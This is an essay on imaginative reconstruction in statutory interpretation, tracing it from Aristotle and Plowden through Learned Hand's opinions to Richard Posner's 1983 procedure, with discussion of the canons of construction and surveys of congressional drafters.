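# Imaginative reconstruction and the judge as a faithful agent of the legislature

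## The unforeseen case and the idea of asking the lawmaker

Imaginative reconstruction is a method of applying a statute to a situation that the legislators who enacted it did not consider. The judge asks how they would have wanted the statute applied there and decides the case accordingly. The American judge Learned Hand practised the method in the mid-twentieth century, and Richard Posner, another federal judge, later named and defended it, but the idea is far older than either of them.

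*The Equity of the Statute*, a history by Edelman, a judge of the High Court of Australia, opens with an example that the English jurist William Blackstone attributed to Cicero. Under an ancient rule, anyone who abandoned a ship in a storm lost all property in it, and the ship and cargo went to those who stayed. A storm came, and everybody left except one passenger who was too sick to move. The ship drifted into port, and the sick man claimed it. The words of the rule entitled him to it because he had stayed aboard. Blackstone reported general agreement that he should get nothing, because the rule was meant to encourage people to risk their lives to save the ship, and he had not done that. The lawmakers were presumably thinking of brave sailors and frightened ones. What would they have wanted done about the sick man if someone had mentioned him before they settled the wording?

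### Why statutes meet cases nobody foresaw

A statute, such as an Act of Parliament or of Congress, is a law that a legislature passes by vote in a fixed form of words. Judges cannot reword it when it works badly, as they can with the common law, the body of rules they build up from one decision to the next. When the wording of a statute causes problems, they seldom have anyone to ask. The legislators who voted for it may be dead or out of office. Their successors may hold different views, and a new statute from them would usually come too late for the people in court.

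Sometimes nobody remembers who drafted a statute. In an eighteenth-century case on the Statute of Frauds, the English Act of 1677 that required written proof of many transactions, a barrister relied on the great learning of its supposed drafter, Sir Matthew Hale. Edelman recounts that Lord Mansfield pointed out that Hale had died the year before it was drafted. A living drafter may not be much help either. *The Equity of a Statute* (Loyd 1909) cites Lord Halsbury's opinion that the drafter is the worst person to interpret a statute, because he is apt to confuse what he meant to do with the effect of the language he used. Medieval judges were less wary of drafters interpreting their own statutes. Chief Justice Hengham told counsel that he knew the meaning of one statute better than they did because he had drawn it up himself.

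Better drafting reduces these difficulties but does not remove them. The American legal scholar Edward Levi explained why in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), and Posner quoted him on this in 1983. A court must decide a case on particular facts, but no procedure forces legislators to agree on what the situation is, or even on a hypothetical one. They may vote for the same words while picturing quite different events. Exactly what they have decided can therefore remain unclear, even when the subject is uncontroversial and everyone has taken care.

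Circumstances can also change after a statute is passed. *制定法解释中的想象性重构* (Wang, 2017), a Chinese study of imaginative reconstruction, uses the example of the Delaney Clause, an American ban on food additives that cause cancer. When Congress passed it, few carcinogens were known and chemists could detect them only at dangerous levels. Later instruments picked up minute traces, and the Food and Drug Administration argued for an exception where the risk was trivial. A federal appeals court rejected the exception in 1987 because Congress had banned all such additives in plain terms. The wording was clear, but the legislators had never had to consider a carcinogen in a harmless quantity.

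### Textualism and purposivism

Textualism holds that a judge should apply the meaning the enacted words had for a reasonable reader and disregard intentions the legislature never enacted. Green (2024), in *The Misunderstood History of Interpretation in England*, lists the evidence of that meaning: the rest of the statute, the circumstances of its passage, and the dictionaries, newspapers, novels and law reports of the time. American textualists have mostly refused to consult legislative history, meaning committee reports, debates, earlier drafts and other records of how a statute was made. Basile (2026), in *Old Textualism, New Juristocracy*, observes that many lawyers ground their textualism in the separation of powers at the American Founding. Others appeal to equal treatment, and *Textualism as an Equality Practice?* cites Justice Neil Gorsuch's argument that under textualism even the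 least powerful get the benefit of the law as written. A textualist need not read word by word. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of sex" protected gay and transgender workers. Gorsuch concluded from the words that it did. Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered, in a dissent described in *Faces of Formalism*, that good textualism follows the ordinary meaning of a phrase rather than the literal meaning of its separate words.

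Purposivism is the view that a judge should read a statute to advance the aim for which the legislature passed it. Its classic formula comes from *Heydon's Case* (1584), which *The History of Statutory Interpretation* (Blatt 1985) sets out. The judges were to ask what the common law had been before the Act, what "mischief" it had failed to deal with, what remedy Parliament had chosen, and what the true reason for the remedy was. They were then to prefer the construction that suppressed the mischief and advanced the remedy. A modern purposivist must also choose whose aim counts. Green distinguishes the aims that legislators really had from the aims that a reasonable legislature would have had, given the text and the occasion. Legislative history is good evidence of the legislators' actual aims. English courts today prefer the aims of a reasonable legislature, and generally ignore evidence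 of what legislators had in mind.

### What was thought, what was written, what would have been said

The outcome of the sick passenger's claim depends on which question the judge asks. If the judge asks what the lawmakers actually had in mind, the question is one of historical fact, and it has no answer here because nobody had thought about him. If the judge asks what the words mean, the passenger has a good claim, since he stayed. If the judge asks what the lawmakers would have said about him, he probably loses. This last question is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Debates and committee reports may be evidence of what the lawmakers would have said, but they cannot contain the answer itself.

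These inquiries are easy to confuse. Lord Reid, a British judge whom *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2020) discusses, held that anyone construing a document should stand "in the shoes" of its makers and take account of the facts they knew. Reid was describing how to understand words that the makers did use. Imaginative reconstruction takes the same imaginative effort, but uses it to answer an unforeseen case with a decision that the makers never took.

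Imaginative reconstruction also differs from purposivism, though the two often lead to the same result. A legislature can have a goal and still refuse some of the sacrifices needed to achieve it. A judge may know that Congress wanted food free of carcinogens without knowing whether it would have given up a useful additive to avoid a negligible risk.

A judge following Hand or Posner has to imagine the views of the actual legislators, not ask what rule he or she would make. Wang counts the Swiss Civil Code as an official adoption of imaginative reconstruction, because its first article requires a judge who finds no applicable rule in the code or in custom to decide by the rule that he would make as legislator. That classification is generous, since the Swiss judge imagines being the legislator but keeps his or her own views.

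### Aristotle's absent legislator

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses equity (*epieikeia*), the fairness that corrects strict legal justice. He argues that every law is general, but on some subjects no general statement is correct in all cases. Legislators therefore write down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle blames the irregularity of human affairs for these errors, not the legislator or the law. When a case arises that the legislator's simple wording fails to provide for, the right course is for the judge "to say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present" and what he "would have put into his law if he had known". Aristotle compares the result to the lead rule used by builders on Lesbos, a measuring strip soft enough to bend to the shape of the stone.

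Translators differ on what kind of failure Aristotle meant. In the version just quoted, the difficult case is "not covered by the universal statement", which suggests a gap in the law. In another translation of the chapter, *Of equity*, it is "an exception to this rule", so the law's words cover the case but should not. The sick passenger's case is of the second kind.

Aristotle also imagines two situations in this sentence. In one, the legislator is present at the hearing and gives a ruling. In the other, he learns of the case while still drafting and writes the law differently. The two may lead to different answers. For example, a legislator who foresaw the invalid's case while drafting might have thought it too rare to deserve a clause, but might still have awarded him nothing if present at the hearing.

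Aristotle recommends consulting the legislator because the result is just, and better than what the general wording would produce. He does not present it as obedience to a superior body, and the legislator he imagines is a single sensible person. Many later readers took the chapter to mean that judges may depart from the law when it leads to injustice. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, argues that this reading is inconsistent with other things Aristotle wrote, some of them in the same discussion. The passage is a secure source for the idea of asking the absent legislator, but a much weaker authority for any particular view of how much power this gives a judge.

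### Plowden's conversation with the lawmaker

The English version of the idea was called "the equity of a statute". It meant applying a statute according to its reason when the letter reached too far or not far enough. It was unrelated to the Court of Chancery, the separate court that administered the rules English lawyers call equity. Sir Edward Coke, whom Loyd quotes, justified the doctrine by the limits of foresight, since lawmakers "could not possibly set down all cases in express terms". The fullest account is a long note that Edmund Plowden, an Elizabethan lawyer who published reports of decided cases, added to his report of *Eyston v. Studd* (1574).

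In the dispute, a husband and wife conveyed away land that belonged to the wife and took it back in a form that would pass it to the children of their marriage. They had a son, the husband died, and the widow remarried and conveyed the land again, this time for the benefit of herself and her new husband. The son sued, claiming that she had forfeited the land under an Act of 1495. The letter of the Act covered what she had done. But Parliament had passed it against widows who used property that came from their husbands to disinherit the husbands' heirs, and this land had always been the widow's own. The whole court held that there was no forfeiture, because the case was outside the intention of the people who made the Act.

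Plowden drew from this a general lesson about the letter and sense of a statute, which he compared to body and soul and to the shell and kernel of a nut. He said that a reader unsure whether to narrow or widen a statute's words ought "to suppose that the law-maker is present", put the doubtful question to him, and give "such an answer as you imagine he would have done". In *Eyston*, a judge using this method notices that the words cover the widow, but that this looks wrong because the land was her own inheritance. The judge then asks the imagined lawmaker whether he meant a woman to lose her own family's land under an Act to protect her husband's. The judge works out the answer from the reason for the Act. Protecting the husband's heirs does not require taking from the wife what was never his, so the lawmaker answers no, and the judge reads an exception into the words.

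The same imagined conversation can also widen a statute. Wang imagines a rule against walking dogs in a park, made by lawmakers who never thought about cats, and suggests that cats are similar enough to be covered. Under Plowden's procedure, however, the answer depends on why the lawmakers made the rule. If they were worried about fouled grass, they would probably have included cats. If they were worried about large animals knocking over children, they would not have. The judge has to attribute a reason to the lawmakers before imagining their answer, and because the judge imagines both sides of the conversation, no one else is there to object if the reason is wrong.

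Scholars dispute how far Plowden's lawmaker was a real person. Loyd, setting aside the metaphors, thinks judges were looking for the lawmaker's intention and used the spirit of the statute as a guide when that intention was in doubt. Green disagrees. He thinks early-modern judges appealed to "intent" to justify the reading they considered morally best, politely assuming that Parliament was wise, just and rational. Edelman's view lies between these. He thinks judges applied a standard of justice from outside the statute, but could not adopt a reading that the hypothetical maker of that particular law would have rejected. *Eyston* cannot settle the dispute, because on its facts justice and the purpose of the Act supported the same result. The difference would show in a case where the enacting legislature was known to be harsh. A judge seeking justice would imagine a kinder lawmaker than the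 one who voted, while a judge bound to the enacting legislature would have to reproduce its harshness.

Blackstone still defended equity of this sort in the 1760s, as a power to except circumstances that the legislator would have excepted had he foreseen them. But he warned that, while law without equity was hard, equity without law would be worse, because it "would make every judge a legislator". This concern prevailed in the nineteenth century. Lord Tenterden conceded that the legislature might well have provided for other cases if somebody had drawn its attention to them, but still thought it "much safer and better to rely on and abide by the plain words". Edelman gives several reasons for the change. Judges no longer drafted the statutes they applied, as they sometimes had in early English law. The separation of powers had made judicial correction of a statute look like legislation. And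 people could not fairly be bound by a law whose terms they had no means of knowing.

The question survived the doctrine's decline. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate, and the New York statute on wills contained no exception for murderers. The majority of the state's highest court asked whether the lawmakers, if consulted, would have let him inherit, and held that he could not. It quoted a later version of Plowden's instruction in which the imagined lawmaker is "an upright and reasonable man". Edelman objects that we can learn from such a person's answer what law ought to have been passed, but little about the law that was. The objection is fair, although it is hard to believe that the real legislators would have disagreed in this case. Nebraska's highest court soon heard the case of a father who had killed his daughter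 to inherit from her. According to Wang, it first reasoned as the New York majority had, but on rehearing it held that the statute was clear and left no room for a decision by conscience.

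## The question Learned Hand put to a statute

American judges went on asking what lawmakers would have said long after the phrase "equity of a statute" fell out of use, and Learned Hand asked more openly than most. He sat on the federal bench for over fifty years, first in a trial court in New York and then on the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Lancaster (1956), in *Judge Learned Hand and the Limits of Judicial Discretion*, put the number of his opinions at more than two thousand. Hand worded the question slightly differently from case to case, and he kept returning to the text as he answered it. He never wrote out a procedure for difficult statutes, but Posner later did, drawing on Hand's example.

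### A debt from the wrong war

In 1935 an Italian insurance company, the Assicurazioni Generali, came to owe an American named Cabell about $7,000 for legal services. By 1942 the United States was at war with Italy. The government took over the company's American assets and gave control of them to an official called the Alien Property Custodian. Cabell asked the Custodian for his money, the Custodian refused, and Cabell sued.

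He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in October 1917, during the First World War. Section 9(a) allowed any non-enemy creditor of an enemy to claim payment out of the seized property, and to sue if the government would not pay. But Congress had added section 9(e) in 1920 and tightened it in 1928. The section disallowed any debt that was not "owing to and owned by the claimant prior to October 6, 1917", and any debt for which the creditor had not filed a claim before the Settlement of War Claims Act of March 1928. Those words barred Cabell's claim, because he had earned the money eighteen years after the 1917 cutoff and seven years after the filing deadline. The trial judge dismissed the suit.

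An Act from 1917 still governed the dispute because Congress had written most of it as permanent law. It defined the beginning of a war as the day on which Congress "has declared or shall declare war". The Act therefore lay dormant in peacetime and came back into effect in December 1941 without Congress voting on it again, with the dates in section 9(e) unchanged.

Hand (1945), in *Cabell v. Markham*, first treated the Act as though Congress had enacted all of it on 8 December 1941. Read that way, the two subsections flatly contradicted each other, since one allowed creditors to sue and the other shut out nearly all of them. He then looked for signs that section 9(e) belonged to the earlier war. It opened with a rule about the citizens of any country that "was associated with the United States" in fighting "the war". The past tense suggested a war that was over, and "associated" suggested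 the First World War, when American officials had carefully avoided implying that the country had allies. If the opening rule concerned only that war, it would be unreasonable to apply the time limits that followed it more widely.

His main argument concerned the Act as a whole. Congress had designed a plan to be suspended in peace and revived in war. Hand wrote that nobody could seriously believe Congress meant to have this plan "permanently mutilated" by a time limit made for the first war alone. According to Hand, the government's only answer was that judges may not depart from the literal meaning of the words, whatever the effect on the plan. He replied by listing Supreme Court decisions that had departed from it, and he quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had said that courts do not do their duty by telling a legislature, "We see what you are driving at, but you have not said it".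 In the sentence for which lawyers remember the opinion, Hand wrote that a mature legal system does not "make a fortress out of the dictionary", because statutes always have some purpose "whose sympathetic and imaginative discovery is the surest guide to their meaning". He accepted that the words, even taken literally, are the primary and ordinarily the most reliable source of that meaning. In this case, however, he read an unstated condition into the time limits, confining them to property seized in the First World War, so Cabell's suit could go ahead.

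Hand concluded that the words "were intended" to be limited in this way, but the legislators of 1920 and 1928 probably gave no thought to the next war. His conclusion makes better sense as a claim about what they would have said if someone had asked them whether a creditor in a later war must have filed his claim by 1928. They would surely have said no, because a legislature that gives creditors a right to sue in future wars does not also want them to file before the debt exists. A textualist could have reached the same result, because the past tense, the dates and the neighbouring subsection are all part of the enacted text. *Cabell* is good evidence that a judge can reconstruct an answer with confidence when every alternative is absurd, but few disputes that reach an appeal court are so one-sided.

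The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Markham v. Cabell* in December 1945. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, repeated Hand's line about the dictionary and relied on the same clues in the wording. He also cited committee reports. In 1928 a Senate committee had justified the filing deadline on the ground that claimants had already had more than ten years to file, which was a sensible reason to cut off claims from the First World War but not to reject debts from the Second. Justice Harold Burton, concurring, traced section 9 through nine amendments. The first, in 1919, had put a provision about the First World War into the permanent opening paragraph, but Congress took it out in 1920 and kept the permanent and temporary parts separate from then on. Burton thought it "beyond reason" to require that a claim be more than 24 years old.

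Douglas, however, imagined a different legislature from Hand's. Hand had pretended that Congress enacted the whole statute in December 1941. Douglas said that the Court would have "quite a different case" if Congress had really done so, since it was free to bar creditors from seized property. Legislators who voted for those dates in 1941 would presumably have meant to keep the creditors out. For Douglas, Cabell won because the Congresses of 1920 and 1928 had been dealing with claims that already existed. Hand's pretence exposed the contradiction between the two subsections, but the wishes to reconstruct were those of the earlier Congresses.

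The government also made a practical argument that the Supreme Court declined to weigh. In 1941 Congress had given the President much broader powers over foreign property than anyone held in the earlier war, and creditors of foreigners whose funds the Treasury had merely frozen could not sue as of right. If Cabell could sue, the government argued, creditors of enemies would be better off than many creditors of friendly foreigners, and they would race one another to court for the seized assets. Legislators might well have taken these concerns seriously had someone described Cabell's claim to them in 1941. Douglas answered that, however good the arguments were, they raised "questions of policy for Congress", and that the Court would not treat the right to sue as withdrawn without a clear sign. He left open whether Cabell could actually collect his money from the seized property. The Court was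 willing to say what purpose the old dates served, but not to guess whether a later Congress, had it thought about the matter, would have abolished a right that it had left on the books.

### A welder's place in the queue

The answer was much less obvious in *Fishgold v. Sullivan Drydock & Repair Corporation* (1946). Abraham Fishgold started work as a welder at a Brooklyn shipyard in December 1942. He entered the Army the following May, was honourably discharged in July 1944, and got his job back in August. When the yard ran short of work in the spring of 1945, it sent Fishgold home on nine days and kept on other welders who had not served in the forces but had been at the yard longer, as its agreement with the union required. Fishgold sued for his lost wages. Time magazine put the sum at $94.60 and called the larger issue "explosive", because many returning soldiers could make the same demand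 for what people called super-seniority.

The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 required an employer to restore a returning serviceman to his old position or to one "of like seniority, status, and pay". He was to return "without loss of seniority", and the employer could not discharge him "from such position without cause within one year". The parties in *Fishgold v. Sullivan Dry Dock & Repair Corporation* disputed whether a few days without work amounted to a discharge from the position. The trial judge thought so. He was "convinced that Congress had in mind" a year in which a veteran could readjust without open competition from his fellow employees.

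Hand reversed the decision, and the first part of his opinion is close textual argument. Hand argued that a position of "like" seniority is one of the same seniority, so a veteran who took a substitute job could not gain seniority, and it would be absurd if a veteran who got his own job back could. The phrase "without loss of seniority" showed that Congress was worried about veterans falling behind, and it would be an odd way to express a decision to put them first. Hand also looked up "discharge" and "lay-off" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that the first ordinarily meant dismissal and the second a temporary stoppage. This was consistent with his warning about dictionaries a year earlier, which was against relying on them alone.

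He then turned to the circumstances in which Congress had passed the Act in September 1940, when the country was alarmed about its defences but still at peace. Both presidential candidates were insisting that no troops would go overseas. The Act limited service to one year, and Congress had no idea of the "appalling experiences" ahead of the men it was calling up. Most of them were unmarried and under thirty. Hand therefore thought it unlikely that Congress would have agreed to give them priority at work over men in their thirties, forties or fifties with wives and children to support. By 1946 the privilege might look like a poor return for what they had done, but he wrote that the court's task was "to reconstruct, as best we may, what was the purpose of Congress" when it chose those words, not to decide what would now be proper.

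A judge guided by public sympathy in the first year after the war would probably have found for the veteran. Hand evidently felt some of that sympathy, since he ended by hoping that nobody would take the decision as indifference to those who had risked their lives. But he attributed to the Congress of 1940 an outlook that he did not expect readers in 1946 to share. The method requires this if the enacting legislature is to count for anything.

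The weakness of Hand's argument lies in the case he asked the legislators to imagine, a conflict between young bachelors and middle-aged fathers. Harrie Chase, the dissenting judge, looked at the facts before the court, where the worker with the better claim under the union's rules had started at the yard about a month and a half before Fishgold. Hand did not ask whether the Congress of 1940 would have accepted a clause allowing an employer to send a conscript home unpaid, in the year after his service, so that a man hired six weeks before him could keep working. Perhaps neither that clause nor the proposal Hand imagined would have passed. Predicting that Congress would have rejected one rule does not establish that it would have accepted the opposite rule, and the prediction may change with the description of the case.

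Chase also argued that judges should read a statute made for veterans liberally in their favour, and that the promise of a year in "such position" meant a year of actual work and pay, provided there was work to do. On Hand's reading, the promise added little for a man in a closed shop, where everyone had to belong to the union and the union would not allow a dismissal without cause anyway. Hand admitted this, but replied that many people worked outside unions and the protection was worth having for them. Chase saw no reason why Congress would have wanted to treat the two groups differently.

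The judges also disagreed about what Congress had done since 1940. In March 1944 the Director of Selective Service ruled that an employer could not displace a reinstated veteran in favour of someone with greater seniority. In December Congress amended the section on another point but left the disputed words unchanged. Chase thought this was strong evidence that Congress accepted the ruling. Hand thought that finding approval in the amendment would be "clutching at straws and relying on phantoms". He pointed out that the National War Labor Board had taken the opposite view, and that there was no basis for supposing that Congress knew about one set of rulings but not the other. He also argued that Congress would not have made such a large change in industrial relations without giving notice to the unions.

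The trial judge, Hand and Chase each claimed to know what the same Congress had wanted, but they disagreed. Hand took the disagreement as a reason not to be "too sure" of his own conclusion and urged that the question reach the Supreme Court quickly. Within months, the Court upheld his result in *Fishgold v. Sullivan Drydock & Repair Corp* (1946), and *Payne v. Wright Aeronautical Corp* later referred to the super-seniority that the Court had "condemned" there. The Supreme Court's decision settled the law, but agreement among judges in 1946 is only indirect evidence of how legislators would have voted in 1940.

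### How the wording changed

Hand had been using the language of imagination since early in his career. In *Lehigh Valley Coal Co. v. Yensavage* (1914), a coal company tried to escape liability for an injury in its mine by arguing that its miners were independent contractors, not employees. Hand thought this absurd, because the miners had no capital and carried on the company's only business. He wrote that courts should construe such statutes with some imagination of the purposes behind them, not as "theorems of Euclid". At this stage the judge imagines a purpose but does not put a question to imagined legislators.

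Learned Hand described this approach in *Guiseppi v. Walling*, a June 1944 case about the embroidery trade. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 allowed an Administrator to issue minimum-wage orders for particular industries and to include any terms he found necessary "to prevent the circumvention" of them. He found that a minimum wage for embroidery would be unenforceable while people sewed at home, so he banned home work. Employers and home workers objected that Congress would have mentioned so drastic a power if it had meant to grant it. The opinion by Frank (1944) upheld the ban, relying on the statute's general words and its practical needs. Hand agreed with the result but wrote separately. He said there was no surer way to misread a document than to read it literally. Judges had to put themselves in the place of those who had uttered the words and "try to divine how they would have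 dealt with the unforeseen situation". The words were by far the best evidence of that, but they were not final.

This is probably Hand's clearest statement of the method, but home work was an awkward subject for it because some legislators had foreseen the issue. As Frank recounted, the Senate had voted to name "industrial homework" among the practices that an order could restrict or prohibit. The House then passed a quite different bill, and the committee that reconciled the two dropped the list without giving a reason. Its members may have thought that the general words already covered home work, or they may have given up the power as part of a bargain. Frank found the history too ambiguous to show that Congress had withheld the power. That is fair, but the history hardly shows that nobody had considered the matter. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Gemsco, Inc. v. Walling* (1945).

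A month after the embroidery case, Hand (1944), in *Borella v. Borden Co*, applied the same Act to the porters, lift operators and night watchmen of an office building in New York. The building belonged to Borden, a dairy company that ran its business from 58 per cent of the rentable space but handled no milk there. The workers could claim overtime pay only if they were engaged in producing goods for commerce, which under the Act included any occupation "necessary to the production" of the goods. The Supreme Court had already held that the Act covered people who looked after buildings in which others made goods. The question in *Borella* was whether it also covered people who looked after a building from which managers directed the work.

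Hand refused to reach that result by small steps, from the worker who handles milk to the foreman, from the foreman to the superintendent, and so on up. He thought legislators use ordinary, imprecise words and do not expect anyone to treat them as premises in a proof. The judge should find the underlying purpose and try to work out "how we think persons, actuated by such a purpose, would have dealt with" the occasion if it had been presented to them at the time. Congress had protected the people who kept premises fit for artisans and shipping clerks, and Hand could "conjure up no reason" for leaving out those who did the same for the president and the cashiers. He called this process hazardous, but said judges could not escape it once they gave up literal interpretation, which he said was far more unreliable. Judge Thomas Swan dissented briefly because he thought the building staff were too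 remote from production. In *Borden Co. v. Borella* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Hand that the Act covered the building staff.

Hand put his question to different people in these two cases, though he did not draw attention to it. In the embroidery case he asked the people who had uttered the words, and in the dairy case he asked persons "actuated by such a purpose", who need not resemble any actual member of Congress. A real legislator who wanted better wages for factory workers might also have wanted to leave office porters to state law, to spare employers some expense, or to keep the votes of colleagues who wanted these things. An imaginary person moved only by the Act's purpose has none of these reasons to limit its coverage. Hand did consider the first reason, but he attributed resistance to his reading to "a vague compunction" about invading fields that Congress must have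 meant to leave to local regulation, and said that he did not share it. He also accepted that a statute's policy lies in its limits as much as in its commands, but he found no limiting words in this one. As Hand worded it in *Borella*, the method is very close to purposivism.

In *United States v. Klinger* (1952), Hand returned to the legislators. By then eighty years old, he wrote that the question of what Congress "intended" usually has no answer, if it means what any person or group actually had in mind. Judges, he said, "flinch as we may", project themselves into the position of those who uttered the words and "impute" to them a way of dealing with the concrete occasion. "Impute" is a franker verb than any he had used in 1944, because it means that judges supply an answer rather than divine one that is already there.

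### The surgeon in the street

Hand had explained his reasons to the public much earlier, in a national radio talk on 14 May 1933 entitled "How Far Is a Judge Free in Rendering a Decision?" *Learned Hand's Two Concepts of (Judicial) Liberty* (Zaremby, 2013) examines the talk in detail. Hand began with two popular views of a judge's job. Some people want a judge to follow his conscience and ignore technical rules. Others want him never to depart from the literal words of the law, since a judge who decides by his own sense of justice takes over a power that belongs to the government. Hand thought the second group had the better reason but misunderstood what reading a law involves.

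Hand's example was an old story that Blackstone had also used, about a surgeon who bleeds a man in the street to save his life where the law forbids drawing blood in the street. The words cover the surgeon, but Hand said that nobody would think him guilty, and that people would not long put up with a judge who did. Governments have to write laws in common speech so that those who must obey can understand them, but common speech is not exact enough to sort every case in advance. Hand concluded that it was "not enough for the judge just to use a dictionary", because a judge who applies the words literally may pervert what the lawmakers plainly meant in general, or may leave out something they had every reason to provide for.

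Hand said that the judge in such a case works out what the lawmaker would have thought of the surgeon. He cannot discover what the lawmaker did intend, because the lawmaker could not know which cases would arise and so had no intention about the surgeon. Hand warned that a judge who looks for what the government would have intended, but did not say, attributes to it what he thinks it ought to have said, which is "very close to substituting what he himself thinks right". A judge must beware of taking over the government's role, although he has to do so in a small way to carry out its commands at all.

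This danger arises when the judge and the legislature might disagree. In the surgeon's case, the judge wants to acquit and any sane legislator would have wanted the same, so the result would be the same whichever opinion the judge followed. For cases where they might differ, Hand offered a rule, which Lancaster quotes at length, that the judge should go no further than "he is sure the government would have gone" if it had faced the case. "If he is in doubt he must stop." Hand's reason was democratic. A judge may be certain of the just result and still be unable to tell whether the conflicting interests in society would have arrived at it. Hand held that the judge must not put his own will in place of theirs, even if his is more just.

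This is a strict test, and not all of Hand's later opinions pass it. In *Cabell* he sounded sure, saying that Congress "could not conceivably" have meant the old dates to apply to the new war. In *Borella* he described the process as hazardous and went ahead. In *Fishgold* he thought the veteran's reading extremely improbable, warned himself against excessive confidence, and decided against the veteran. It is also unclear what stopping would have meant in *Fishgold*. When the literal words are plain, a judge in doubt can stop at them, and the surgeon is convicted or the creditor loses. But *Fishgold* was a dispute about what "discharge" meant. A judge in doubt about that has no agreed literal meaning to fall back on and must still decide who bears the loss of nine days' wages.

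### What Hand did not explain

In the radio talk Hand told judges to serve the common will that assemblies express, and added "never mind" what the founders of the country had thought that common will was. Four years earlier he had given a lecture on whether a common will exists, and, as Zaremby recounts, he was doubtful. Hand said that a statute more often represents "the insistence of a compact and formidable minority" than the will of a majority, and that everyone else puts up with it. In his view, the common will was little more than the existence of a peaceful way to change the law when enough powerful people find it irksome. If that is right, a judge who asks what "the government" would have wanted may be asking about the wishes of a faction and the indifference of its opponents.

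Hand's fullest reply came in a wartime address on judicial independence, which Lancaster summarises. He described legislation as a compromise among interests that had all had a chance to press their case in public and before committees, and said judges should enforce it loyally until the same process changed it. The only canon of interpretation such laws needed was "to understand what the real accord was". But treating a statute as a compromise fits badly with the question he had asked in *Borella*. Each side to a compromise gives something up, and the terms they agree on may reflect bargaining strength more than any shared aim. People moved by the statute's purpose, having made no such concessions, would extend it to the porters without hesitation. Hand left no guidance on whether a judge should follow the compromise or the purpose when an unforeseen case falls just outside what the parties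 discussed.

Hand also did not settle how much the imagined lawmakers should know. To answer Cabell's claim, the legislators of 1928 have to be told about a second war and a debt from 1935. In *Fishgold*, Hand imagined the Congress of 1940 without knowledge of the war that followed, and his argument relied heavily on its ignorance. If that Congress had known what its conscripts would go through, it might well have decided for Fishgold. Hand did not explain why he treated the two cases differently, though there may be a good reason. Cabell's debt was itself the unforeseen case, whereas the soldiers' suffering was a reason to be more generous in a case that Congress had at least partly provided for.

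Hand was most candid about the risk that a judge will mistake his own opinion for the legislature's, but he offered the least help with it. According to Lancaster, he wanted judges to be widely read, sceptical of their own certainties and free of the prejudices of their class. These are good habits, but they don't give a judge a way to test a particular decision. The rule about being sure relies on the same judgment that may be at fault, since a judge who has unknowingly consulted his own views will find the imagined legislature's answer very clear. Finding out how often people project their own preferences in this way requires experiments, and Hand had only his own experience to go on.

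## Posner's procedure and the evidence it uses

Richard Posner turned Hand's habit into a set of instructions. He had taught law at the University of Chicago before joining the federal appeals court in that city in 1981. In 1983 he published *Statutory Interpretation—in the Classroom and in the Courtroom* in the university's law review. In it he criticized law schools for giving too little attention to legislation, and he gave imaginative reconstruction its name.

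### Rules for a legislature that foresees everything

Posner proposed imaginative reconstruction to replace the canons of construction, the stock rules judges use to read statutes. He objected that canons often come in opposing pairs, so a judge can cite whichever one suits the result, and that citing a canon makes a decision look mechanical when the judge is making new law. His main complaint was that most canons treat Congress as omniscient. Rules based on the assumption of perfect foresight are least reliable in cases Congress did not foresee, which is where judges most need help.

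The rule against surplusage, for example, is described in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* as an instruction to give effect to each word and clause of a statute. Posner pointed out that judicial opinions and academic articles are full of superfluous words, and he saw no reason to think that legislators write more carefully than judges and professors. A statute produced by hard negotiation may well contain repetition.

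Thirty years later, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman 2013) reported interviews about such rules with 137 congressional staff, most of them lawyers responsible for drafting bills. Sixty-two per cent knew the rule against surplusage by name, but 18 per cent said that it rarely applies and another 45 per cent that it applies only sometimes. Drafters repeat themselves on purpose, to make sure they cover everything or because a senator or lobbyist wants to see a particular word. In one bill the phrase "medical service providers" already covered hospitals, but the drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. A judge who follows the rule will reason that the extra word must add something, so hospitals cannot be medical service providers. If another section of the Act mentions only medical service providers, the judge will then leave hospitals out of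 it, which is the opposite of what the drafters wanted. The staff volunteered and may know these rules better than their colleagues do, but that is unlikely to have made them exaggerate how often they ignore one.

Posner made the same complaint about the canon called *expressio unius*, under which a statute that names some things excludes the things it does not name. He thought this made sense only if every omission was deliberate. The survey supports him less on this point. About a third of the staff said that naming some things always or often signals the exclusion of others, and only a tenth thought the presumption usually ran the other way. Most of the rest said that they used a word such as "including" when they wanted a list to stay open. Some admitted that drafters are sloppy, or forget to consider what an exception in one part of a statute implies for another part. The canon seems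 sound for things that the drafters could have listed and chose not to, but it is a poor guide to cases they did not foresee. Someone who left bicycles off a list of vehicles in 1920 probably meant to exclude them, but did not decide anything about drones.

Some scholars defend the canons without relying on what Congress foresaw. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) put hypothetical scenarios to 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to find out which canons match the way ordinary people understand rules. A judge can use a canon that passes this test to work out how readers will understand a statute, whether or not the legislators thought of everything. This is a good answer to Posner if the judge is a textualist, but it does not help a judge who wants to know what the legislators would have said about something they never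 considered.

### What the judge collects

Posner did not number his steps, but his instructions come to this:

1. The judge studies the language, structure and apparent purpose of the statute, together with its background, its legislative history and related statutes.
2. The judge adds the values and attitudes of the period when the legislature passed it.
3. The judge looks for any sign of how freely the legislature wanted courts to read it.
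4. The judge imagines how the enacting legislators would have wanted the statute applied to the case. If they struck a compromise and its lines are still visible, the judge follows the compromise.
5. If the search finds nothing, the judge may choose the reading that is easiest for courts to administer, or the one that best serves the public interest, and should admit to being creative.

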